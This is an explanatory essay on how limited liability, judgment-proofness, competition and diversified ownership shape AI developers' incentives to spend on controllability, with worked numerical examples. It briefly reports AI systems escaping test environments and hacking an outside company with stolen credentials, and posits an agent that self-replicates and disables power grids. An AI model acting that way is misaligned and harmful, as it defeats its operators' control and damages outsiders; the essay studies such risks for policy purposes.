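# Limited liability and who bears the risk of AI catastrophe: how strong are companies' incentives to keep AI controllable?

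## Who pays when an AI system causes a catastrophe

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its debts, including damages. Almost all large companies have limited liability, including the developers of the most capable AI systems. It makes little difference to victims when a company can pay for the harm it causes, but a great deal when the harm costs more than the company owns. Some of the accidents that AI researchers worry about would cost far more than that. Owners who face only a small part of a loss may spend too little on preventing it.

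For AI developers, prevention depends largely on controllability, the degree to which the people responsible for an AI system can direct, correct and stop it. A loss of control is an event in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Small incidents of roughly this kind have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*). Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed similar break-ins by their own models.

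Suppose a developer whose shares are worth $100 billion runs an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent escapes its operator's control, copies itself to outside servers and disables power grids and payment systems before anyone can shut it down. It does $1 trillion of damage, nearly all of it to people who never dealt with the developer. The company is invented, but the sum is within the range of past disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

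### Following the bill

The developer owes nothing until a court finds it liable, which depends partly on the legal standard. Under negligence, the developer is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, so if it tested and contained its agent as carefully as a reasonable developer would, the victims bear the whole trillion. Under strict liability, the developer is liable for the harm it caused, however careful it was. It is unsettled which standard would apply to an escaped agent and how liability would be split between the company that built a system and the customer who deployed it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the dispute over that split. What follows assumes the best case for the victims, in which the court holds the developer liable for everything.

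The developer's insurers pay first. Suppose they cover $300 million, roughly what OpenAI reportedly has, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Even the most cover that any company can buy on the commercial market, which Trout (2025) puts at about $20 billion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would pay only 2 percent of this bill.

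Creditors can then turn to the company's own assets, but the amount they recover can be much less than its stock-market value of $100 billion. The share price reflects the profits investors expect, and the disaster has just wiped out most of those. Much of what remains is hard to sell. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, points out that AI start-ups' assets are largely algorithms, brand and employees' knowledge, and the employees can leave. Suppose that selling everything, including the chips and buildings, raises $40 billion.

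The company is now bankrupt, and the lenders who took its data centres as security collect before the victims do. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) describes the American rule that people with a tort claim (a claim for a civil wrong, such as negligent injury) rank behind secured lenders and share what is left with ordinary creditors in proportion to what each is owed. If the company owes the secured lenders $10 billion and owes suppliers and bondholders another $10 billion, the victims, suppliers and bondholders all get about three cents on the dollar.

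| Who pays | Amount | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.3 billion | $999.7 billion |
| The company, after secured lenders have collected | $29.7 billion | $970 billion |
| Shareholders, beyond what they invested | nothing | $970 billion |
| Victims, and any government that helps them | $970 billion | |

Limited liability applies in the third row. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, explain the rule with a person who pays $100 for stock and "risks that $100, but no more". The developer's shareholders lose everything they put in before any lender loses money, and together they are $100 billion poorer. But they do not have to pay the rest, and neither do the managers merely because the company owes it. Judges do sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay, which Easterbrook and Fischel compare to lightning because it is "rare,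 severe, and unprincipled".

The people who lost power and savings bear the remaining $970 billion unless a government steps in. Governments have arranged to do this in other fields. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) cites public reinsurance against terrorism and indemnity schemes for nuclear operators, and CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy insurance up to a limit and the public bears the risk of anything larger, an arrangement that *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) criticizes. A backstop of this kind pays victims with money from taxpayers, who had no more say in the developer's precautions than the victims did.

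Economists call a cost of this sort an externality because it falls on people who did not choose the activity that causes it. They call the developer judgment-proof because it does not have enough money to pay the full damages a court could award, so the prospect of paying them does not fully deter it. Limited liability is a separate rule that stops victims from collecting the rest from the company's owners, who may have plenty of money. Abolishing that rule would raise the limit on what victims could recover but not remove it, since shareholders can go bankrupt too, as Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge.

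A judgment-proof company can also benefit when a case settles before a verdict. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a firm with $10 million in assets and $50 million of insurance that does $150 million of damage. The victim estimates a two-thirds chance of winning in court. A win would yield only the $60 million that the firm and its insurer can pay, so a trial is worth $40 million on average, and the victim is better off accepting $45 million from the insurer. The firm then keeps its $10 million. If its shareholders were liable and could pay the full damages, a trial would be worth $100 million on average, and the victim would refuse anything less.

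### Why the law protects shareholders anyway

If the law made shareholders pay the damages in proportion to their holdings, a saver with $10,000 in the developer's shares would lose the $10,000 and owe another $97,000. Few people would buy shares on those terms without knowing a lot about the company, and almost nobody would buy shares in fifty companies, because they could lose their home if any one of them caused a catastrophe.

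The core of the standard case for limited liability is that it lets strangers pool money in a business that none of them runs. Easterbrook and Fischel describe several benefits. Because shareholders' losses are capped, they don't need to watch the managers closely. They don't need to watch one another either. If creditors could pursue whichever shareholders had money, each shareholder would worry about the others selling their shares to people who couldn't pay. With limited liability, a share is worth the same to a rich buyer as to a poor one, so it can trade at a single price on an open market, and an outsider can buy up a badly run company and replace its management. Investors can spread their wealth over many firms, which makes capital cheaper. Managers can also take on a risky project that is worth its cost on average, such as a new product, without exposing investors to ruin. That last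 benefit matters for AI because developers spend billions before they know what a system will be able to do.

The losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A bank that lends to a hazardous company can charge more interest, and employees can ask for higher pay, but a stranger whose hospital loses power because of an AI agent had no chance to ask for anything. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, companies therefore spend too little on precautions, and too much money flows into hazardous industries, because a business can be profitable for its owners while doing more harm than good overall. The effect is strongest for a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the agent's escape means $1 billion in expected damage, but only $100 million in expected losses for the owners.

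Easterbrook and Fischel grant that some of this risk goes uncompensated but think critics exaggerate it, mainly because companies have reasons to insure for more than they own. That argument is persuasive for a trucking firm but barely so for an AI developer whose insurers would pay between 0.03 and 2 percent of the damage. They also argue that limited liability has survived and that companies would have created it by contract if the law had not provided it. But *Limited Liability and the Development of Capital Markets*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, notes that British firms were slow to adopt limited liability in the years after nineteenth-century reforms made it available, which the traditional account does not explain.

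Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for debts to lenders but end it for tort claims, with each shareholder owing a share of the shortfall in proportion to their holding. Shareholders would then have no need to care how rich the others are, which removes part of Easterbrook and Fischel's case, but not the saver's $97,000. Both pairs conclude that the balance of costs and benefits is an empirical matter.

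### Three sizes of harm

How much a cap on a company's losses weakens its incentive to keep an AI system controllable depends on the size of the harm, and it helps to distinguish three sizes.

Payable harm is harm that the company can pay for and survive. For example, Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS. Limited liability hardly matters for such harm, because if the law makes the company pay, its owners bear the cost and have a reason to avoid it.

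Ruinous harm is harm that the company cannot pay for but its leaders survive. The escaped agent is an example. In this range, the owners' loss does not grow with the damage. Whether the agent does $200 billion of damage or $2 trillion, the shareholders lose the same $100 billion, and the founder loses a fortune on paper but is still alive and free. At the upper end there may not even be a court case, because, as Weil points out, a disaster could be so disruptive that the legal system no longer functions.

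Fatal harm kills the company's leaders along with a great many other people, and in the worst case everyone. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing an extinction-level event. No company could pay for harm on this scale, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* observes that governments are judgment-proof against it too. Yet the company's leaders have more at stake than in a ruinous disaster, because limited liability protects their savings but not their lives.

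Whether a judgment would ruin a company depends on the company's finances. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all absorb a $20 billion judgment, while many of the AI start-ups of mid-2025 plausibly could not. Trout also expects that measures against catastrophes short of extinction would lower the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. If the same precautions guard against both, a founder who takes them for fear of dying also protects the public from lesser disasters. Weil is fairly optimistic that preventing harms companies can pay for would also help prevent harms they cannot, but he allows that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harms might do little about the larger ones.

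### What customers pay for

Developers already spend money on control because customers don't want to buy agents that ignore instructions. A customer notices when an agent deletes the wrong files or invents a company policy, and can switch to a rival. Trout argues that competition therefore rewards work on frequent, visible failures. For example, made-up answers have slowed the use of chatbots in banks' core business, so a developer that fixed this problem would win a lot of business.

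Developers get almost no market reward for preventing rare, very large harm to outsiders. Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and very large (above $100 million). A coding agent that plants a bug in a widely used platform could do enormous damage, but at least some of the victims would be customers who might have paid for a safer product. Trout's example of rare, very large harm to outsiders, published in December 2025, was a model that copies itself out of a test and commits major cybercrimes. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face seven months later did a small version of this. Hugging Face was an outsider, and the failure began in a testing environment that customers never see.

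The two kinds of control overlap. Training an agent to stop when a customer tells it to may also help when it is doing something dangerous. It is hard to say how much they overlap, and there is little direct evidence that companies neglect the kind needed to prevent catastrophes. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. That fits his view that the neglect concerns catastrophes, but the survey measured opinion rather than spending, and the respondents may have cared less about bias.

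### Founders and rulers

An authoritarian ruler who used AI to watch the population and direct the police would also depend on keeping it under control. If the harm from losing control were small enough to pay for, the ruler could draw on the treasury, as a company could draw on its assets. Fatal harm would kill founder and ruler alike. Their risks differ most between these extremes. If the AI that keeps a ruler in power escaped, the ruler could lose office, freedom or life, even where a similar escape would leave a company's founder poorer but safe.

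The ruler therefore seems to have the stronger personal reason to keep AI controllable. But a founder may also care about the company's future profits, about reputation, or about the fate of humanity, and a ruler can fear losing power without caring about the public. Do company leaders have enough to lose, or strong enough convictions, to be careful even though they would not pay for all the damage? And would a ruler with everything to lose take more care than they do, in ways that also protect other people?

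## How a ceiling on losses changes spending on control

Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid causing a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own. Shavell (1986) based a model of accidents on this observation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, and much later work on companies that cannot pay for the harm they do builds on his model. The model can also be used to calculate how much less an AI developer would spend on control because its owners' losses are capped.

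It needs four quantities. The company spends x on control. The chance of a disaster is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The disaster does harm H, and the most that the owners can lose is A. Society as a whole pays for both the precautions and the damage, so it does best by choosing the x that minimises

x + p(x)H,

the cost of the precautions plus the average harm. The owners pay for all of the precautions but for no more than A of the damage. They minimise

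x + p(x) · min(H, A),

where min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. In both cases it makes sense to keep spending until another dollar on control saves less than a dollar of expected loss. The owners reach that point sooner because they count a smaller loss.

Shavell wrote about individuals, whose A is their wealth. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that the analysis is similar for firms, as long as the people they hurt are not their customers, who would pay more for a safer product.

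Shavell's original example of a company is an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on making it safe.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. If one of a developer's AI systems caused a disaster, the world would lose $20 trillion and the developer's owners would lose $1.5 trillion. The chance of disaster is 2 percent if the developer spends nothing on control. Each $1 billion of spending removes about a tenth of the remaining chance, so spending x billion dollars lowers it to p(x) = 2% × e^(−0.1x).

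The first dollar spent on control prevents $40 of expected harm to society. Each further dollar prevents less, and the return falls to $1 when spending reaches about $36.9 billion and the chance of disaster is 0.05 percent. The first dollar saves the owners only $3, so they stop at about $11.0 billion, which leaves a 0.67 percent chance of disaster.

| Loss that the decision-maker counts | Spending on control | Remaining chance of disaster | Average harm to everyone |
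|---|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion (society) | $36.9 billion | 0.05% | $10 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $11.0 billion | 0.67% | $133 billion |
| $750 billion | $4.1 billion | 1.33% | $267 billion |
| $130 billion | nothing | 2% | $400 billion |

With this formula, someone who counts a loss of L spends ln(k·p0·L)/k and leaves a risk of 1/(k·L), where p0 is the starting risk (2 percent) and k is the effectiveness of spending (0.1 per $1 billion). The owners therefore leave a risk H/A times as high as society would, which here is 13.3 times. Although they bear only 7.5 percent of the loss, they spend 30 percent of what society would. A developer in this position could truthfully say it had spent $11 billion on control and removed two-thirds of the risk, while the public still faced well over $100 billion of expected harm.

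A more dangerous technology doesn't change the ratio of the remaining risks. If the starting risk were 4 percent, society and the owners would each spend another $6.9 billion and end up with the same remaining risks as before.

If the owners have only $130 billion at stake, the first dollar spent on control saves them 26 cents, so they spend nothing. In this example, they spend on control only if they have more than $500 billion at stake. Shavell proved that his model always has such a cut-off. People with assets below it take no care, and above it their care rises with their assets.

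The ceiling also affects whether the developer builds the system at all. The owners expect to bear about $21 billion, made up of $11 billion in spending on control and $10 billion in average losses from a disaster. They will build any system worth more than that to them. But when everyone's losses are counted, a system run with this much care costs $144 billion on average. The owners would build one worth $50 billion, and the world would be worse off for it. With society's level of care, the same system would have been worth building, because precautions and average harm would have totaled only $47 billion.

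### Strict liability and negligence

The example assumes strict liability. Under negligence, if a court set due care (the care it considers reasonable) at the $36.9 billion that is best for society, a developer that spent this much would escape liability entirely. Under strict liability, the same spending would only make liability less likely. Negligence therefore gives a stronger incentive, and in Shavell's model a company that could pay for most, but not all, of the harm will still take full care. Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) had already analysed this effect in a simpler model, with no insurance and with defendants who are indifferent to risk.

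The stronger incentive is still too weak to make the developer in the example meet the court's standard. Full care would cost it $36.9 billion, while ignoring the standard costs its owners $21 billion on average, so it spends the same $11 billion as under strict liability. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) gives the general condition for this choice. With the numbers here, the developer meets the standard only if its owners have at least $7.4 trillion at stake, a little over a third of the harm.

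A less demanding court might reduce the risk more. If it set due care at $20 billion, the developer would comply, because $20 billion is less than $21 billion, and the chance of disaster would be 0.27 percent instead of 0.67 percent.

All this holds only if the court's verdict is what ruins the owners. If a disaster would destroy the business anyway, because customers left or the government shut it down, then meeting the standard would not save the $1.5 trillion, and the two rules would lead to the same spending. The ranking of the rules also depends on what form care takes. Shavell treats care as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence does. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that negligence is better only under some conditions, which may not hold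 once courts ask what actually caused the harm.

### Why rich companies have more to protect

A is the value that the owners lose, and it can be much larger than the sum that victims collect. The bankrupt developer described earlier left about $40 billion for everyone with a claim on it, but cost its shareholders $100 billion. Most of the difference was franchise value, the value of the future profits a company forfeits if it is ruined. Victims cannot collect profits that the company will now never earn. The owners lose them all the same, so they have a reason to protect them. Two developers with identical chips, cash and insurance may therefore differ a great deal in how careful they are, if investors expect far more from one than from the other. (For a ruler, A would include office and perhaps life.)

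The theory comes from banking. When a government insures deposits at a fixed price, depositors have little reason to care what a bank does with their money, and the bank can take risks at the insurer's expense. Yet American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, with no serious trouble until the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that banks had avoided risk to protect their valuable charters, and that they bought riskier assets and held less capital once growing competition reduced the charters' value. Keeley (1988), a working paper with the same title, tested this idea using data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

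Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) report that Keeley did find such a link, and they model the idea in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. In the model, a bank can invest prudently or gamble. The gamble earns less on average but pays the bank more if it succeeds, and if it fails, the regulator closes the bank. The bank invests prudently when the future profits it would lose by closing are large compared with what it could gain by gambling now. Competition lowers future profits and so makes gambling more attractive. Requiring owners to put in more of their own money gives them more to lose today, but it also reduces the future profits that encourage prudence. Hellmann and colleagues therefore favour adding to these rules a limit on the interest banks can offer depositors, which protects profits and so encourages prudence.

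If AI developers behave the same way, a price war would make them less careful even if none of them were racing to build anything. In the worked example, halving the owners' stake from $1.5 trillion to $750 billion cuts spending on control by more than half and doubles the risk. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, by contrast, banks that thin margins have brought closer to failure may respond by making safer loans. Competition still makes them more likely to fail, because the lost profit raises the risk of failure more than the safer loans reduce it.

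Franchise value encourages care only to the extent that a disaster would destroy it. Trout lists the prospect of a government bailout among the things that can limit a firm's losses. A developer might also escape blame if nobody could trace back to it an agent that had copied itself across the internet. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest distinguish a defendant who cannot pay from one whom nobody sues, and a developer could be both. If investigators had only a one-in-three chance of tracing the disaster in the example, the owners would expect to lose $500 billion instead of $1.5 trillion, which is just low enough for them to stop spending on control.

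### Why a company near ruin gambles

A low A makes owners indifferent to control. Debt can go further and give them a reason to seek risk.

If a developer has assets worth $10 billion and must repay lenders $12 billion next year, the lenders will take everything and the shareholders will get nothing unless something changes. The managers could release a new agent before they have finished testing it. There is a 30 percent chance that it succeeds and raises the company's assets to $20 billion, and a 70 percent chance that it fails and leaves the company with nothing. The release lowers the average value of the assets from $10 billion to $6 billion, but it gives the shareholders, who would otherwise get nothing, a 30 percent chance of $8 billion, worth $2.4 billion on average. The lenders lose $6.4 billion on average. If the agent fails, any harm it does to outsiders makes no difference to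 the shareholders, because their shares are already worthless.

Shares in an indebted company work like a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. The shareholders can "buy" the company's assets from its lenders by repaying the $12 billion. They will do so if the assets turn out to be worth more than that, and walk away if they are worth less. If the assets are worth V and the debt is D, the shares end up worth V − D or zero, whichever is larger. Greater uncertainty about V makes the option more valuable, because it raises the possible gains while the worst outcome stays at zero.

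A financially healthy company has no such reason to gamble. If the same developer had $40 billion in assets, and the release would either add or subtract $10 billion with the same odds as before, its shareholders would bear the whole average loss of $4 billion.

Even when a company has no debt, its owners have the option of handing it over instead of paying full damages to the people it harms. In the worked example, where the harm exceeds the owners' stake by $18.5 trillion and the remaining risk is 0.67 percent, that option is worth about $123 billion, and the public receives nothing for providing it.

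Bankers call a last bet of this kind "gambling on resurrection". *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, a Bank of England working paper, finds that banks' risk-taking jumps at certain levels of capital, so a modest loss can turn a prudent bank into a reckless one. In the paper's model, minimum capital rules have little long-run effect, and frequent audits are the main way to restrain the gambling. If AI developers are similar, the finances of the weakest developer may matter more than the average. The theory describes what shareholders would want, but managers who expect to need another job, or who fear what the agent might do, may refuse the bet.

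### Precautions that make a disaster smaller

In Shavell's model, precautions lower the chance of an accident but not the harm it does. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest point out that a pilot's care works this way, since it prevents crashes without making them less deadly, but that lifeboats save many of the people on board in a shipwreck without making one less likely. An AI developer can take both kinds of precaution. Training and testing an agent make it less likely to escape, while limiting the number of copies it can run, or rehearsing how to shut it down everywhere at once, would reduce the harm if it did.

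A ceiling on losses does more to discourage precautions that limit the damage. Reducing the harm from $20 trillion to $5 trillion saves owners nothing if the most they can lose is $1.5 trillion. They gain only if the harm drops below that amount. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest therefore find that when precautions affect only the size of the harm, companies with enough at stake take the right amount of care and the rest take none.

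A company that can reduce both the chance of a disaster and the harm it would cause may reject a precaution that would benefit society. Suppose the developer in the worked example could spend $12 billion on a shutdown system that limited the harm from any disaster to $1 trillion. Another $6.9 billion spent on lowering the chance of disaster would then be enough, and the total cost of precautions and expected harm would fall from $46.9 billion to $28.9 billion. But the owners' own expected cost would rise from $21 billion to $28.9 billion, so they would not build the system. They would pay at most about $4 billion for it, and nothing if it limited the harm only to $2 trillion.

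Without the shutdown system, the developer spends $11 billion on making a disaster less likely, more than the $6.9 billion that would be right if it had the system. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show more generally that a company that cannot pay for the harm it might do may spend too much on preventing accidents and nothing on limiting the damage. A large testing budget is therefore weak evidence that a developer is acting as if it would pay for all the damage. The evidence would be stronger if the developer also paid for measures that help only after something has gone wrong.

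### Racing against rivals

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer has no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other, and at e = 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

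If a team that doesn't know how capable anyone is, including itself, cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e on average, where e is how much the team minds losing. With n teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one in n cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e·n). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams and the same μ and e, it is 80 percent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose complete safety.

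Teams in this model cut corners even though a disaster is the worst outcome for any of them. A company that would be worthless if a rival won has no franchise value to protect in that case, so it risks little by hurrying. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that players who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. But the players were not running companies, and their choices could not cause real harm.

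The ceiling on losses still matters in a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that causes a disaster ends up with a payoff of 0, never less, much like owners under limited liability. If that team also had to pay a penalty worth half the prize, the two teams that chose a safety level of s = 0.5 would choose 0.83 instead, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 17 percent. A penalty as large as the prize would lead them to choose complete safety. The penalty works because it falls only on the team that caused the disaster, so a team can avoid it by letting a careless rival win.

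*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit all rivals alike has no effect on each one's decision, so only the fear of being overtaken matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leader gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm does better by slowing down. In between, either outcome is possible. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also counted some of society's losses. A ceiling on losses would then have the opposite effect, and firms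 would slow down only at a higher level of danger.

The two models differ on whether secrecy helps. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when everyone's capability is public. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The results differ because of timing. In the first model, teams choose their level of safety once, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In the second, firms keep adjusting, so each can risk slowing down if it would quickly notice the other speeding up. Continual adjustment seems closer to how AI companies compete, although they can hide what they are building for months.

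A third model suggests that rivalry could matter more than the ceiling. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three labs in the last stage of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the best pace for the three labs together would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4 percent. That pace is chosen without counting harm to outsiders, so the whole reduction comes from the labs' concern for their own stakes.

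The figures are only illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce the racing speed, so the model is not evidence that competition is what makes real labs hurry. Gan attributes about two-thirds of the extra risk to the contest for market leadership, or less than half if the racing labs face a 25 percent chance of catastrophe rather than 75 percent. The rest arises because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026, but it doesn't limit their speed and would not slow the race in Gan's model.

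### Changing the assumptions

The factor of 13.3 in the worked example depends on the formula for p(x). If the returns to spending fell off faster, so that the risk was p0/(1 + cx) for some constant c, the owners would leave only 3.7 times (the square root of 13.3) as much risk as society would. The direction of the effect depends much less on the formula. Shavell proved in 2005 that, for any p(x) that falls at a slowing rate, people who cannot pay for all the harm take too little care, and the poorer they are, the less care they take. His proof covers precautions that affect only the chance of harm, and it treats care as effort rather than spending. When care costs money, each dollar spent on control is a dollar that victims could no longer collect after a catastrophe, which makes control slightly cheaper for the owners. With a 2 percent risk, this discount is at most two cents on the dollar.

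The result that owners with $130 billion at stake spend nothing is less certain. In the 2005 model, Shavell assumed that the first precautions are extremely effective, so everyone takes some. AI developers have cheap and useful precautions available, and customers pay for part of the work on control. The result of zero spending fits precautions that are expensive and protect only outsiders better.

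Uncertainty about the size of the disaster widens the gap. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be $1 trillion or $39 trillion. The average is still $20 trillion, so society would still spend $36.9 billion. But the owners would lose $1 trillion in the smaller disaster and $1.5 trillion in the larger one, an average of $1.25 trillion, so they would spend $9.2 billion instead of $11.0 billion. Owners take less of the expected harm into account when more of it comes from rare extremes.

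Whether a higher ceiling would lead to more care depends mostly on whether more spending would still reduce the risk. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that spending on safety against extreme risks probably responds little to incentives, and that raising a developer's liability far above about $200 billion would lead it to cut back its activity rather than take more care. In the worked example, by contrast, owners with $200 billion at stake spend nothing on control, and they start spending only when they have more than $500 billion to lose. The example assumes that each additional billion dollars removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If nobody yet knows how to control a very capable system, the money may reduce the risk by much less than that, and owners who stood to lose more would have to protect themselves by building such systems later, or not at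 all.

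## What diversified shareholders and founders would lose, in theory

The calculations so far have treated a company's owners as one person with one amount to lose. A real developer's shares might belong partly to a pension fund that also holds shares in thousands of other companies and partly to a founder who owns little else. The same disaster would cost them very different fractions of their wealth.

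A diversified shareholder spreads their wealth over many companies, so one with 2 percent of it in an AI company would lose little if the company failed. If the company could take a bet with an even chance of tripling its value or destroying it, this shareholder would want it to, because their wealth would either grow by 4 percent or shrink by 2 percent. Someone who owned nothing but the company would probably refuse. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, explain that American corporate governance encourages managers to take risks as a diversified shareholder would. Managers' careers depend on a single firm, which tends to make them more cautious than such shareholders would like, so companies tie their pay to the share price.

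But a catastrophe that ruined the developer might also destroy 20 percent of the investor's other holdings, for example by cutting off power and payments. The investor would then lose the 2 percent of their wealth held in the developer and a fifth of the other 98 percent, or 21.6 percent in total. About nine-tenths of that loss would come from the other holdings. An investor who anticipated this should want the developer to be more careful than the developer's own value would justify.

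### The case for cautious shareholders

Armour and Gordon made this argument about banks after the 2008 financial crisis. When a large bank fails, other banks that lent to it lose money, its hurried asset sales push down the value of their holdings, and firms that relied on it for credit may have to abandon good projects. The bank's share price does not fully reflect these costs, so managers who maximise that price may take risks that leave their diversified shareholders poorer overall. Armour and Gordon cite studies of the crisis in which the banks whose executives had the strongest incentives to raise the share price took the greatest risks and suffered the greatest losses. This fits the argument, although banks that already wanted to take risks may have chosen to pay their executives that way.

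Other legal scholars have extended the idea to the whole economy. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so it owns both companies that cause widespread harm and companies that suffer from it. According to *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023), Madison Condon argued in 2020 that such an owner should want to reduce the harm at its source. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) describes this theory, often called the "universal owner" theory, as increasingly influential.

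Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, derives a similar conclusion from standard investment theory. Owning many companies protects investors against the failure of any one, but not against systematic risk, which affects most companies at once. Fund managers therefore serve their clients by supporting shareholder proposals that would reduce systematic risk. Gordon suggests climate change, financial instability and social instability as sources of such risk. An AI agent that disabled payment systems would threaten at least financial stability.

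Index funds also own shares in competing companies. An investor with equal stakes in two developers gains little when one takes customers from the other, and so has little reason to want either to rush to beat the other. If rival labs had the same owners, and those owners could control them, the extra risk that Gan attributes to competition for market leadership might largely disappear.

### Why shareholders might still favour speed

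An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and how easily it can fail. An investor has $1 million, of which $20,000 is in a developer that could release a new system early. If the release goes well, the developer's shares gain 10 percent. The release also has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that wipes out the developer and a fifth of the investor's other holdings.

| What the investor counts | Average gain or loss from an early release |
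|---|---|
| The developer's shares | +$1,560 |
| Damage to the other holdings | −$3,920 |
| Both | −$2,360 |
| Both, if success also makes the other holdings 0.5 percent more valuable | +$2,442 |

The release raises the developer's share price but leaves the investor worse off, as Armour and Gordon would predict. But AI could also make the other companies in the portfolio more productive, and a gain of only a quarter of one percent would reverse the result. Carbon emissions seldom bring such gains to the companies they harm. The relevant gain may be small, however, because the alternative to an early release is usually a later one. If six more months of testing would remove most of the danger, the investor would give up only six months of higher productivity by waiting.

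A portfolio's losses also exclude most of the harm a catastrophe would do to people. Tallarita points out that index funds take account of climate damage to large corporations but not to consumers or very small firms. The funds also invest disproportionately in rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's population but provide only 8 percent of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

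Deaths affect a portfolio's value only through their effect on profits. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts the number of Covid-19 deaths in the United States at 1.3 million. American agencies typically value a life at $10 million, which implies a loss of $13 trillion, or less if adjusted for the victims' ages. Yet American share prices rose over 2020. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Addressing Excessive Risk-Taking in the Financial Sector* likewise argues that large banks' gambles can benefit their investors while harming the public.

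Investors' impatience, one of Tallarita's objections, matters much less for AI than for climate change because an AI disaster could happen soon. A fund that owned 1 percent of the global economy would pay $809 million in 2023 for a $1 trillion benefit to the market in 2150 if it discounted the future at 2 percent a year, but less than $2 million at the 7 percent typical of the stock market. If the benefit were only ten years away, the fund would pay $8.2 billion at the lower rate and $5.1 billion at the higher one.

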